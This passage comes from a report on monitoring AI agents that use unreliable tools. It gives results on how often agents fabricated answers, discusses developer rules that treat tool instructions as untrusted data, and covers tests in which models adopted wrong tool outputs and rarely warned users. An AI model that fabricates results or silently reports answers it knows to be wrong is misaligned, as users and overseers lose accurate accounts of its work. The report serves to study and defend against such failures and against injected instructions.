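- If the answer contains no value to check, the code asks the agent to restate its result.
- A language model then judges whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

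The agent can revise its answer once after a rejection, so a mistaken rejection doesn't have to ruin a good answer. Code replaced the earlier design's model-based vetoes, which had blocked nearly as many correct answers as wrong ones.

In runs with a fault, the monitor raised the share of correct results from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered the share of fabricated results from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the final model-based check, 54.7% of results were correct and 13.4% were fabricated. The two Llama models improved most. The smaller one's share of correct results rose from 19% to 39%, and the larger one's rose from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5's share of fabricated results fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its share of correct results also fell, by 5.7 points.

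The monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps. Each additional correct result required about 60 calls to a stronger model. Most of these calls reviewed steps after an error had appeared. The final checks need at most one model call, so they add little overhead even for tools that seldom fail.

These checks can't catch a tool that is itself wrong, because they use its outputs as the standard. For the agent that added up only half of a revenue table, the code would add up the same half and get the same wrong total. With partial data, the full monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without the model-based check didn't lower it (40.7%). In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted, since no tool had reported an error.

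The second check could even block an agent from correcting a wrong output. If a calculator returns 205 and the agent works out the correct answer, 25, the code rejects 25 because it appears in no tool output. A harness needs outside information to check the tool, such as a second source, a known answer or a constraint on the result. For the half-read table, a separate query for the row count would have revealed the gap. It would not reveal a stale table, which can have the right number of rows but the wrong values.

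### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish guidance on how their models should treat tool outputs. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, asks it to use judgement about tool results, search results and documents. For example, Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty", but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. Anthropic adds that it may issue further guidelines on how to weight search results of differing reliability.

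The advice on programming tools is sensible for a tool that is nearly always right, but less clearly so for one that may have silently changed, because a good reputation reflects past performance and evidence against the tool arrives gradually. An agent that waits for "clear evidence" might still trust the lookup fully after two errors in a row, when the two-state filter, at a hazard rate of 1 in 100, would already give a 65% probability that the lookup had degraded. An agent that lowers the tool's weight with each error doesn't have to decide when the evidence has become clear.

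Trusting a tool's output as information is different from obeying instructions in it. A lookup tool that is right 99% of the time still has no authority to order a refund, and a user who has that authority may be wrong about a sum. Anthropic asks Claude to treat instructions in tool results, including those from its own sub-agents, as information, not commands. OpenAI took the same position in the first version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Mowshowitz reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that this version ranked tools below the platform, the developer and the user, and told the model to assume that tool outputs contain "untrusted data".

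This rule protects an agent from text planted in a web page, but not from a stale stock count, which contains no instruction. Still, an unexpected command in a tool's output suggests that someone has tampered with the source, so the agent should refuse the command and also give the accompanying data less weight.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). An agent that follows this would tell the user about an unresolved conflict with a tool. The Spec also has a new section on memories, earlier conversations and context from tools (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). Newsroom America says this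 section is meant to help the model understand people's intentions and preferences, which is separate from whether a tool's data are correct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice.

In tests, models have fallen short of this guidance. Anthropic wants scepticism towards unreliable websites, but the six models that Yang and colleagues tested with labelled search results adopted wrong answers about as often from Reuters as from Reddit. In the same study, two Qwen models often adopted a wrong number from the code executor after writing the correct one in their reasoning, even though the mismatch was strong evidence of a fault. Models also rarely warned the user, although OpenAI values admitting uncertainty.

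Most of those models came from other developers, so the results don't directly test either document. The closest evidence is the small search test that included Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In that test, altered results made each model lose at least a third of its correct answers. Both companies expect gaps between their documents and their models' behaviour. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution’s ideals", and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".
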